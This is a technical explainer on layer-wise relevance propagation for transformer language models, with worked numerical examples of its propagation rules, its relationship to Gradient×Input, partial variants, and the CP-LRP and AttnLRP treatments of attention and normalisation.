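# Layer-wise relevance propagation and its partial variants for tracing model activations back to input tokens

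## What relevance propagation computes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single number that a neural network has computed, such as the score of a predicted word. It divides that number backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every part of the input has a share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers, where the shares form a heatmap over the pixels. In a language model, the shares belong to words or pieces of words.

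The share assigned to a neuron or an input is its *relevance*, and the number the backward pass starts from is the *starting value*. Partial variants of LRP run only part of the backward pass or start it in the middle of the network, but they use the same few rules as the full pass.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. This list has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 3,072 in Llama-3.2-3B. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

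Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from other positions, uses the softmax function to turn the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the value vectors of those positions in proportion to the weights. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Normalisation steps rescale the vector so that its entries keep a standard size. At the end, the model takes the dot product of the vector at the last position with one output vector for each entry in its vocabulary. Each product is a logit, the raw score of one possible next token, and a final softmax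 converts the logits into probabilities.

An LRP pass usually starts from one logit, but it can also start from the difference between two logits, in which case the token scores explain why the model favours one word over another. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this with the singular and plural forms of a verb.

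### The attribution problem

Bach and colleagues define the attribution problem for a network with output f(x) as finding a score R for each input so that the scores add up, at least approximately, to f(x). A positive score marks evidence for the output and a negative score marks evidence against it. In a linear model, each input's score is simply the input times its weight, because the output is the sum of these products. A deep network's output can't be read off as a sum in this way, because its layers mix the inputs and transform the results nonlinearly.

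LRP asks for the sum at every layer instead of only at the input:

f(x) = … = Σ R(layer l+1) = Σ R(layer l) = … = Σ R(input layer)

Conservation requires each layer to hold the same total relevance as the layer above it. Propagating relevance one layer at a time helps because a network is close to linear between neighbouring layers.

Conservation fixes only the total relevance, so whether the right inputs receive it depends on the rule that divides it. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) points out that a method could spread the output evenly over all pixels, or give all of it to the first pixel, and still conserve it perfectly. Bach and colleagues give a subtler example for a linear classifier. If a method divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term, the scores add up correctly, but every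 input takes the sign of the output, so no input can count as evidence against it. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy with different results.

### Three rules

A neuron j receives inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. Input i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, its value times the weight on the connection. The neuron adds up these contributions and a constant called the bias to get zⱼ = Σᵢzᵢⱼ + bⱼ. It then applies a non-linear function g to zⱼ, and the result is its activation. A common choice for g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

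The basic rule divides the neuron's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to the contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

The arrow marks a message from neuron j back to input i. An input that feeds several neurons gets a message from each, and its relevance is the sum of those messages. If an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the neuron's total, its message has the opposite sign to the neuron's relevance. The rule applies to any sum, including the additions in the residual stream. For example, if a stream entry of 4 and a block output of −1 add to 3, and the result has relevance 6, then the stream entry gets 8 and the block output gets −2.

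The trouble comes when contributions nearly cancel. Let a neuron with relevance 1 receive 5 and −4.99. The sum is 0.01, and the basic rule sends back 500 and −499. The total is still 1, but the two scores say almost nothing about the size of the effect. The epsilon rule keeps the denominator away from zero by adding a small constant ε with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

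Bach and colleagues proposed the epsilon rule alongside an alternative that treats positive and negative contributions separately and weights the two groups by chosen factors. The epsilon rule became the usual choice for language models. According to Arras and colleagues, it works well on text, while other rules work better for the convolutional layers of image models.

The identity rule applies to the element-wise activation function g. Because g has one input and one output, the output's relevance passes unchanged to the input. The shape of g still matters indirectly because it determines the neuron's activation, which in turn determines how much relevance the neuron receives from the layer above.

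These rules do not cover every operation in a transformer. Attention multiplies two computed quantities, and normalisation divides by a computed quantity. The main transformer versions of LRP differ in how they treat these operations.

### A worked example

A small example network takes two tokens, A and B, each with an embedding of two numbers. Token A is (1, 2) and token B is (2, 1), so the four inputs are 1, 2, 2 and 1. They feed into two hidden ReLU neurons, h₁ and h₂. The weights into h₁ are 2, 1, 1 and −2, and the weights into h₂ are 1, −1, 1 and 1. There are no biases, and the output is 3h₁ − h₂.

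In the forward pass, h₁ = 2 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 4 and h₂ = 1 − 2 + 2 + 1 = 2. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output is 12 − 2 = 10, and relevance propagation starts from this value.

In the backward pass, h₁ gets relevance 12 and h₂ gets −2, the amounts they contribute to the output sum. The identity rule passes both values through the ReLU unchanged. The basic rule then divides 12 among the inputs of h₁ in the proportions 2 : 2 : 2 : −2, and −2 among the inputs of h₂ in the proportions 1 : −2 : 2 : 1.

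| Input | Value | Contribution to h₁ | Contribution to h₂ | Relevance via h₁ | Relevance via h₂ | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (token A) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| x₂ (token A) | 2 | 2 | −2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| x₃ (token B) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| x₄ (token B) | 1 | −2 | 1 | −6 | −1 | −7 |
| Sum | | 4 | 2 | 12 | −2 | 10 |

Relevance totals 10 at the output, at the hidden layer and at the inputs, so the pass conserves it. The second input lowers h₂, and h₂ lowers the output, so the input receives a relevance of +2 through h₂.

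The pass produces a score for each embedding dimension, and these are usually added to give one score per token. Token A scores 5 + 8 = 13 and token B scores 4 − 7 = −3. Token A's score is larger than the output, which is normal when another token's score is negative. Adding also hides opposing scores within a token. Token B's 4 and −7 partly cancel, and a token whose dimensions cancelled exactly would score zero and look irrelevant.

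This summing step goes back to *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, in which Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) applied LRP to language for the first time, by their own account. Their model sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics. It represented each word by 300 numbers, passed 800 filters over pairs of neighbouring words, and kept only each filter's highest response in the document. LRP assigned all of a filter's relevance to the position that had produced this response, then summed each word's 300 scores into one. The signs of the scores were informative. In a post about space, the word "ride" had strongly negative relevance when the starting value was the score of any topic other than motorcycles.

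*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), a longer paper by the same group, started from the classifier's raw score for one topic, before the softmax, and set the relevance of all other topics to zero. It also multiplied each word's unsummed scores by the word's embedding and added the results over the document. This gave a summary vector that could reflect which sense of an ambiguous word had mattered.

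### What biases and epsilon absorb

Now give h₁ a bias of 2. Its sum rises from 4 to 6, its part in the output rises from 12 to 18, and the output becomes 16. On the way back the four inputs of h₁ receive 18 × 2/6 = 6 three times and −6 once, exactly as before. That makes 12, and the other 6 stay with the bias. Bach and colleagues give the general formula: the inputs together receive

Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ)

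which here is 18 × (1 − 2/6) = 12. The token scores are still 13 and −3. They add to 10 while the output is 16, so the bias has absorbed 37.5% of the starting value.

A bias can also add relevance. With a bias of −2 on h₁, the output falls to 4, but the token scores are again 13 and −3, which sum to 10.

Whether this breaches conservation depends on the definition. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, follow the convention of treating a bias as one more neuron with a constant activation of one, so its share of the relevance is preserved but belongs to no token. Because biases take a share of the relevance, Arras and colleagues test an implementation by setting all biases in the model to zero. The token scores must then add up to the logit; if they do not, the code has an error.

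The alternative is to share the bias among the inputs. Both of the 2016 text papers did this by adding an equal part of the bias to each contribution. In the example with a bias of 2, each input of h₁ gets an extra 0.5, so the contributions to h₁ become 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and −1.5, and the token scores become 16 and 0. The scores add up to the output again, but token B no longer counts against the output, even though the network hasn't changed. The equal split restores exact conservation, but it doesn't reflect anything the tokens did.

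The stabiliser ε also absorbs some relevance. With no bias and ε = 0.01, a neuron whose contributions sum to 4 loses about a quarter of one percent of its relevance. The neuron from before, with contributions of 5 and −4.99, now sends back 250 and −249.5, which sum to 0.5, so it loses half. The loss is therefore concentrated on neurons where large contributions nearly cancel. As ε grows very large, the relevance sent back by the epsilon rule approaches zero. The 2016 text papers used a variant that also divides ε among the inputs, so a very large ε spreads the relevance evenly over them. Implementations labelled "epsilon rule" can thus behave differently when ε is large.

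### The Taylor reading

In 2015, the proportional rules were largely a convention. Montavon and colleagues, who include several of the inventors of LRP, wrote that the choice among possible rules had been mainly heuristic. They derived the rules using Deep Taylor Decomposition.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point x̃ by a straight line (or its counterpart in many dimensions):

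f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

If the reference point x̃ is a root, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, the output is approximately a sum with one term per input, and each term can serve as that input's relevance. The root acts as a neutral case. For a classifier that detects buildings, the ideal root would be the input photograph with the building blurred away.

Applying a single Taylor expansion to a whole network is difficult because finding a nearby root takes a lot of computation and may fail, and the terms that the linear approximation omits can be large. Deep Taylor Decomposition therefore makes a separate expansion for each neuron, treating the neuron's relevance as a function of the activations one layer below. The roots of these small functions have simple formulas, and each way of choosing a root produces a propagation rule.

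The choice of root matters a great deal, as h₁ from the bias-free example shows. It has inputs 1, 2, 2 and 1, weights 2, 1, 1 and −2, and relevance 12.

| Rule | Reference point | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | All inputs zero | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 | 12 | 0 |
| w² rule | Nearest point at which h₁ is zero | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6 | 6 |
| z⁺ rule | Inputs with positive weights shrunk until h₁ is zero | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

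The w² rule distributes relevance in proportion to squared weights, and the z⁺ rule in proportion to positive contributions only. All three rules conserve the 12 units of relevance, but token B receives either none of them or half, depending on the rule. Each rule compares the actual input with a different neutral input. Choosing a neutral input is awkward for embeddings, because a vector of zeros is not the embedding of an empty or meaningless word.

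Montavon and colleagues proved that the w² and z⁺ rules conserve relevance and never produce negative scores for networks with one hidden layer whose biases are zero or negative. They tested the w² rule on pairs of handwritten digits, using a network of 400 hidden neurons trained to output 100 if the pair contained a digit from 0 to 3 and 0 otherwise. The neuron-by-neuron decomposition kept all of the output, while a single expansion of the whole network around a nearby near-root lost a large fraction of it. For deeper networks, nobody knows the exact function that links a neuron's relevance to the activations below it, so they assumed a simple model of that function. Because the proofs cover far less than a modern transformer, the Taylor reading is best taken as a way to design rules and to see what each one assumes.

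Achtibat and colleagues write a layer's output as a linear approximation, which sums each input times the output's derivative with respect to that input, plus a remainder for whatever the approximation misses. The remainder behaves like a bias and absorbs relevance. To define a rule for any operation, one then chooses where to take the derivative and what to do with the remainder.

### When LRP equals Gradient×Input

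If the reference point is the input itself, the derivative is the ordinary gradient and the result is Gradient×Input, which scores each input by multiplying its value by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. This needs no special rules, because deep-learning libraries already compute gradients.

For linear layers, relevance propagation and gradient times input agree exactly, and Arras and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the relevance Rⱼ of each neuron j equals its value zⱼ times its gradient, so that the gradient is Rⱼ/zⱼ. By the chain rule, the gradient of input i is the sum over j of wᵢⱼ times the gradient of j. Multiplying this by xᵢ gives Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ)·Rⱼ, which is the basic rule. Computing relevance from the gradient requires no division, so no stabiliser is necessary and ε can be zero.

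Whether the agreement extends to the whole network depends on the activation functions. At each activation, Gradient×Input passes back z·g′(z) and the identity rule passes back g(z), both multiplied by the same factor from above. For ReLU, both expressions equal z when z is positive and zero otherwise. In the worked example, the gradients are 5, 4, 2 and −7, and multiplying them by the inputs 1, 2, 2 and 1 gives 5, 8, 4 and −7, the same scores as LRP. The two methods agree for any network built only from linear layers and ReLU, with or without biases, as long as the LRP pass uses the basic rule.

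This is slightly at odds with the original case for LRP. Bach and colleagues argued that derivatives at the input point are not useful for their purpose, since such a derivative may point away from the nearest place where the decision would change. In a ReLU network, however, the basic rule uses exactly those derivatives. Unlike a plain gradient, it multiplies them by the input, and this changes the results. Sensitivity analysis, an older method, scores an input by its squared gradient, and *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes that in a linear model this score is the squared weight, whether or not the feature is present. In the worked example, sensitivity analysis gives token A 25 + 16 = 41 and token B 4 + 49 = 53. It ranks B first and cannot show that B lowered the output.

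Many transformers use smoother activations than ReLU, such as GELU, and for these the identity rule and Gradient×Input give different results. For an input of 1, GELU outputs about 0.84. If the factor from the layer above is 1, the identity rule passes back 0.84 and Gradient×Input passes back 1.08. For an input of −1, the identity rule passes back −0.16 and Gradient×Input passes back +0.08, so the signs also differ.

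Rewriting g(z) in the code as z times the ratio g(z)/z, and having the library treat the ratio as a constant, restores the agreement. The network's output stays the same, but the gradient of this step is now the ratio, so gradient times input gives g(z), as the identity rule requires. Arras and colleagues prove that similar changes reproduce the LRP rules for the other transformer operations, and they credit a 2023 paper by Eberle and colleagues with first using the trick. LRP in a transformer is therefore Gradient×Input on a network whose non-linear steps have altered derivatives, and any advantage over plain Gradient×Input must come from those alterations.

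### Three ways to run part of the pass

The full pass propagates relevance from an output back to the input tokens. There are three ways to make it partial, and the bias-free example illustrates all three.

The backward pass can stop before it reaches the tokens. After one step, the hidden neurons have relevance scores of 12 and −2. Intermediate scores like these are enough for some purposes, such as finding which attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) a prediction depended on. Stopping early also avoids errors from the approximations in the lower layers.

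Relevance propagation can also start from an activation in a hidden layer. The token scores then explain why that neuron or feature is active, regardless of how the model uses it later. Starting from h₁ = 4, the pass gives token A a score of 4 and token B a score of 0. To find out what single neurons respond to, Achtibat and colleagues collect the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, then use this method to trace the activation back to tokens. One neuron in the small language model Phi-1.5 responded to mentions of cold.

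The last option restricts the pass to a subspace, a chosen set of directions in a layer's activations. The pass starts at the output as usual, but at the chosen layer it splits the relevance into the part that belongs to the subspace and a residue, and only the first part continues downwards. If the subspace is h₁ alone, 12 units continue and the residue is −2. Token A ends with 12 and token B with 0. Propagating the residue separately would give them 1 and −3, and the two sets of scores add up to the original 13 and −3. A useful subspace normally mixes many neurons, and splitting relevance between such directions requires separate formulas.

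The pass that started at h₁ and the pass restricted to h₁ gave the same proportions, 4 : 0 and 12 : 0, only because a single neuron was involved. With several neurons, the restricted pass weights each neuron by its effect on the output, while a pass that starts from a hidden feature does not depend on the output.

The literature has no settled name for these variants. "Partial LRP" is used in different senses, often only for stopping early at attention heads; *partial relevance propagation* is the wider term for all three. Incomplete implementations are a separate case because they leave out part of the model without aiming to study a particular part. For example, Arras and colleagues report that early transformer versions of LRP sent no relevance through the activation functions of the MLP blocks.

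### Removing tokens as a check

Leave-one-out (LOO) measures a token's effect directly by removing or masking the token, running the model again and recording the change in the output. In the worked example, setting token A to zeros lowers the output from 10 to −3, a drop of 13 that matches its relevance. Setting token B to zeros raises the output to 12, an increase of 2 rather than the 3 implied by its relevance of −3. The mismatch arises because h₂ turns negative without token B and ReLU sets it to zero, which cannot be predicted by dividing up the original activations.

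A deletion curve plots the model's output as tokens are removed one at a time in order of their scores. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly when the most relevant tokens are removed first (MoRF) and stay high or even rise when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF). In the example, the MoRF curve is 10, −3, 0 and the LeRF curve is 10, 12, 0. The area between two such curves is a common measure of how well the scores match what the model computes.

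## Holding attention weights constant: CP-LRP

Attention and normalisation are the two transformer operations that still need rules. Achtibat and colleagues trace the first use of LRP on attention to a 2017 study of machine translation. That study and a 2021 successor used standard rules for the softmax and the matrix products. These rules did not conserve relevance and could make the scores numerically unstable.

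Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proposed a simpler treatment. It holds the attention weights and the normalisation's standard deviation constant during the backward pass. Attention and normalisation then become linear, so the basic rule applies to them. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation".

### Where Gradient×Input breaks down in attention

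Ali and colleagues started from Gradient×Input, which agrees with LRP in ReLU networks, and looked for the operations at which its total changes. By the chain rule, Gradient×Input is itself a propagation rule:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

This is the basic rule for a linear layer. For any other operation, one can check whether the total relevance is the same on both sides.

Suppose an attention block reads from two positions with attention weights 0.7 and 0.3. To keep the arithmetic short, each value vector is a single number, 2 for the first position and −1 for the second. The output is 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1, which is also the starting value. Gradient×Input assigns 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 to the first value and 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3 to the second, and these already add up to the whole output.

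But the weights also depend on the input, through the queries and keys. Suppose the matching scores before the softmax are 0.847 and 0, which produce weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The derivative of the output with respect to the first score is 0.7 × (2 − 1.1) = 0.63, and 0.847 × 0.63 = 0.534. Because the score is the product of a query and a key, Gradient×Input assigns the full 0.534 to each. This raises the total to 1.1 + 0.534 + 0.534 = 2.168, almost twice the output.

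Ali and colleagues prove the general form of this result:

Σ R(inputs) = Σ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ

Here q is the matching scores, x is the vectors that attention averages, and Covⱼ is the covariance of q and x under the attention weights at position j. In the example the covariance is 0.534. It is rarely zero in practice, because the model computes the scores from the same vectors. When it is negative, relevance disappears instead of doubling. The explanation therefore gives some attention heads too much weight and others too little.

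### Where it breaks down in normalisation

LayerNorm, the normalisation step in BERT and GPT-2, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(Var + ε)

This ε is a small constant inside the model and has nothing to do with the one in the epsilon rule. For Gradient×Input, Ali and colleagues derive

Σ R(xᵢ) = (1 − Var/(Var + ε)) · Σ R(yᵢ)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about one millionth of the relevance survives a single normalisation step.

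This happens because normalisation cancels scale, so doubling every entry of the input barely changes the output. The sum of the Gradient×Input scores measures how the output responds when all entries grow in proportion, so it is close to zero even if the individual scores are large.

A simplified normalisation that only divides a vector by its length shows the effect. It turns the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, into (0.6, 0.8). The starting value is the first entry, 0.6.

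| Method | Score of first entry (3) | Score of second entry (4) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Gradient×Input with the length fixed at 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Drop in output when the entry becomes zero | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Fixing the length restores conservation and gives the first entry the score that its removal would suggest. It also gives the second entry a score of zero, even though that entry reduces the output. Without it, the vector would be shorter and the first entry would come out as 1 instead of 0.6. Plain Gradient×Input captures this suppression quite well but badly understates the first entry's contribution.

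### The two rules

With the attention weights fixed, an attention output is a weighted sum like any other. The value at position i receives

R(vᵢ) = Σⱼ (pᵢⱼvᵢ / Σₖ pₖⱼvₖ) · R(yⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the weight that position j puts on position i. In the example, the two values receive 1.4 and −0.3 and nothing else receives anything, so the total is 1.1. If the layers above had assigned the output a relevance of 2.2, the values would receive 2.8 and −0.6. For full value vectors, the same division applies to each entry separately.

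The idea is older than the transformer. Recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, multiply signals by gates that control how much of each signal passes through. According to Arras and colleagues, treating attention weights as fixed is the same as "signal-take-all", a rule from earlier work on these networks that gives all the relevance of a product to the signal and none to the gate. In attention, the weight acts as the gate and the value as the signal.

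For normalisation, fixing the standard deviation leaves only the subtraction of the mean, which is linear. Take a vector with entries 4, 1 and 1. Its mean is 2, so the first entry becomes 2 after centring, with 4 × ⅔ coming from itself and −⅓ from each of the others. If this centred entry has relevance 6, the basic rule assigns 8, −1 and −1 to the three original entries. Dividing by the standard deviation scales all contributions equally, so it doesn't change their shares of the relevance. LayerNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which doesn't change the shares either, and adds a learned bias, which absorbs relevance like any other bias.

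The 2022 paper introduced the fixed standard deviation as a practical fix. Achtibat and colleagues later derived it from a Taylor expansion around the zero vector. At zero, the derivative of each output entry of the division step is nonzero only for the matching input entry, so that input entry receives all the relevance once the remainder is dropped or shared out.

### Implementation by detaching

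Both rules can be implemented without new backward-pass code by using the detach function in deep-learning libraries, which returns a value unchanged but stops gradients from passing through it. Ali and colleagues apply it to the attention weights in every head and to the standard deviation in every LayerNorm, then run ordinary Gradient×Input on the altered model.

In the attention example, detaching removes the two extra scores of 0.534 and leaves 1.4 and −0.3, as the rule requires.

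The shortcut is also faster because the library computes fewer derivatives. On short movie reviews, an explanation took 0.012 seconds on average, compared with 0.017 for plain Gradient×Input.

### The missing rule for MLP activations

Ali and colleagues changed only attention and normalisation and kept ordinary gradients everywhere else, so their version does not follow the identity rule at activation functions such as GELU. Arras and colleagues point out this gap in the MLP blocks of early implementations.

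Arras and colleagues describe the 2023 paper by Eberle and colleagues as the first implementation they know of for a complete transformer. They also credit it with the detaching strategy, but the 2022 paper had already published that strategy for attention and normalisation, and the 2023 paper extended coverage to the whole model.

The complete version of CP-LRP fixes the attention weights, the standard deviations and each activation's ratio of output to input, which makes the logit a linear function of the token embeddings plus a contribution from the biases. The scores are then inputs times weights, as in a linear model. These weights hold for only one text, because a different text produces different attention patterns and a different linear function.

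### The 2022 experiments

Ali and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets. Seven contained text: the movie reviews of IMDB (50,000) and SST-2 (11,844), three sets of tweets labelled for sentiment, hate or emotion, and two sets of dialogue. For the other two, they used Graphormer, a transformer for graphs. One contained 70,000 handwritten digits cut into patches, and the other, BACE, 1,522 molecules that might block an enzyme. The text classifiers were moderately accurate, at 88.1% on IMDB and 81.3% on SST-2.

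The researchers first checked conservation by plotting each output score against the sum of its input scores for SST-2 and the digits. With CP-LRP, the two were nearly equal, and the researchers attributed the small gaps to biases. With Gradient×Input, the sums were far from the output scores, and on the digits they tended to fall as the output rose.

The activation test then measured whether the scores picked out the right tokens. It started with a text of only placeholder tokens, restored the real tokens from most to least relevant, and recorded the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. The pruning test replaced real tokens with placeholders in order of increasing absolute score and measured how far the logits moved from their original values. A good method has a large area under the curve in the activation test and a small change in logits in the pruning test.

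The comparison included Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, and Generic Attention Explainability (GAE), which combines attention weights with their gradients.

| Method | IMDB, activation | SST-2, activation | Hateful tweets, activation | BACE, activation | IMDB, pruning | SST-2, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 | 0.624 | 2.16 | 3.97 |
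| Attention Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.659 | 0.653 | 1.04 | 2.43 |
| GAE | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.675 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| Attention rule only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 | 0.77 | 2.02 |
| Normalisation rule only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 | 0.69 | 1.78 |
| Both rules | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 | 0.65 | 1.56 |

The two rules together had the best result on all nine datasets in both tests, but most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule. The attention rule alone did slightly worse than plain Gradient×Input on the activation test for IMDB and BACE. Adding it to the normalisation rule raised the activation score by at most 0.015 on any dataset, although it helped more in the pruning test on SST-2. The experiments are therefore strong evidence for fixing the standard deviation but much weaker evidence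 for fixing the attention weights, which is the choice CP-LRP is best known for.

The paper also applied the method to a public sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, to look for gender bias. It propagated relevance back from the difference between the positive and negative outputs and collected the scores of every personal name in the SST-2 reviews. Male and female names had similar distributions of scores. The names that contributed most to a positive classification were mostly those of Western men, such as "Lee" and "Barry", while "Chan", "Castro" and "Saddam Hussein" contributed most to a negative one. Counting names in positive and negative reviews would mix the effect of a name with that of the words around it. Relevance scores separate the two better, but the study did not change any names to confirm the effect.

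### What fixed attention weights leave out

Under CP-LRP, queries, keys and attention weights have zero relevance, so the scores show which values a head passed on but not why it attended to those positions.

Suppose a model continues the text "The car was red and the bike was blue. The colour of the car was" with "red". Suppose also that a head at the last position copies the colour, and that the second "car" contributes only to that head's query. CP-LRP assigns relevance to "red", because the head used its value vector, but assigns none to the second "car" for its part in the choice, even though replacing that word with "bike" would change the answer to "blue". Starting from the difference between the logits of "red" and "blue" doesn't help, because CP-LRP still passes no relevance through the query. The second "car" can receive relevance only by other routes, for example if an earlier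 layer has copied it into a value vector that the model uses later.

This is the main objection of Achtibat and colleagues, whose AttnLRP sends relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. They add that CP-LRP cannot be used to analyze the key and value layers inside attention. That is true of the keys, but the value layers do receive relevance under the fixed-weight rule.

Relevance computed with fixed weights is also an inaccurate estimate of the effect of removing a token. In the example with weights 0.7 and 0.3, masking the first position shifts all the attention to the second and lowers the output from 1.1 to −1, a drop of 2.1, but the first value's relevance is only 1.4. Masking the second position raises the output by 0.9, but the second value's relevance is −0.3.

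Including the softmax does not automatically fix this, because a backward pass can only approximate it. The derivative of 0.63 from the same example implies that lowering the first matching score by 5 would reduce the output by 3.15. The true reduction is about 2.05, since the first weight cannot fall below zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this discrepancy linearisation error. It also describes a structural bias. When all matching scores are equal, the softmax still produces equal, non-zero weights, and a propagation rule may treat this default as evidence from the tokens. CP-LRP avoids both problems by never taking the derivative of the softmax.

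A simpler approximation with a known gap may therefore be more accurate than a fuller one with errors in every layer. In BERT sentiment classifiers, You et al. found that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, clearly on SST but barely on IMDB. This difference may not come from the treatment of the softmax alone, because AttnLRP also divides the relevance of each product between weight and value. Other tests favour AttnLRP, including the deletion tests of Achtibat et al. On the grammar benchmark of Arras et al., CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP on GPT-2 but worse on BERT and Llama.

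## Propagating through the softmax: AttnLRP

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, propagates relevance through the attention weights that CP-LRP holds constant. This requires new rules for products and the softmax. Linear layers keep the epsilon rule, and activation functions keep the identity rule.

### Splitting products equally

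An attention output is a sum of products, each of them a weight times a value. AttnLRP divides the output's relevance among the products with the epsilon rule, then gives half of each product's share to the weight and half to the value. The weight that position j puts on position i receives

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₘ AⱼᵢVᵢₘ · R(Oⱼₘ) / (2Oⱼₘ + ε)

where A stands for the attention weights, V for the values, O for the attention output, and m runs over the entries of the value vector. The formula for a value entry is the same, but it sums over the positions j that read from it.

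In the earlier example, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the values are 2 and −1, and the output and starting relevance are both 1.1. The two products are 1.4 and −0.3. Half of each product goes to the value and half to the weight, so the values receive 0.70 and −0.15, and the weights receive the same amounts, for a total of 1.1. Without the halving, the values and the weights would each receive 1.1, for a total of 2.2. Achtibat and colleagues prove that this doubling occurs whenever the epsilon rule alone handles a product of two computed quantities.

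AttnLRP justifies the equal split in two ways. The first is a Taylor expansion at the actual input, which credits a·b to each factor of the product a·b. The total is then twice the product, and subtracting the excess equally from both factors leaves each with half. The second uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. If absent factors count as zero, the product stays at zero until the last factor is added. Each factor is last equally often, so all factors have the same average.

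Zero is a questionable neutral value for an attention weight, because a head's weights always sum to one. If the neutral weight is 0.5 for each of two positions, the same Shapley calculation divides the first product, 0.7 × 2, into 1.2 for the value and 0.2 for the weight. The equal split also depends on how the factors are grouped. Three factors get a third each if they are multiplied in one step, but if they are multiplied in two steps, one gets a half and the other two get a quarter each.

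The halving compounds over layers. A route through the value vectors of three successive attention layers receives one eighth of the relevance that CP-LRP would give it. Relevance that flows through the residual stream is not halved, so AttnLRP shifts relevance from longer attention routes towards shorter ones.

### The softmax rule

The attention weights now hold 0.55 units of relevance, which must go back to the matching scores z. AttnLRP replaces the softmax with its linear approximation at the actual scores. Raising score i raises its own weight at the rate Aᵢ(1 − Aᵢ) and lowers each other weight j at the rate AᵢAⱼ. The resulting rule is

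R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σⱼ R(Aⱼ))

As Arras and colleagues note, this is simply Gradient×Input applied to the softmax.

With scores of 0.847 and 0, the first score receives 0.847 × (0.70 − 0.7 × 0.55) = 0.27 and the second receives nothing. The softmax absorbs the remaining 0.28. Each score is a product of a query and a key, so the product rule divides the 0.27 equally between the query and the first key.

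| Method | First value | Second value | First key | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 1.40 | −0.30 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 2.17 |
| CP-LRP | 1.40 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| AttnLRP | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

For a single attention block, AttnLRP gives the values half of their Gradient×Input scores and the queries and keys a quarter of theirs. The query's relevance goes to the position that is reading, and the key's relevance goes to the position it reads from. Part of the match between a query and a key can also depend on the words' positions rather than their content, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) treats this positional part as a missing component.

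### Why the softmax keeps some relevance

The linear approximation splits each attention weight into a part that depends on the scores and a remainder. The first weight splits into 0.178 and 0.522, and the second into −0.178 and 0.478. The missing 0.28 goes to the remainders.

Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because the softmax produces equal, non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. They compare this output at zero to the bias of a linear layer. They require conservation for products and normalisation because these operations give zero for an input of zero.

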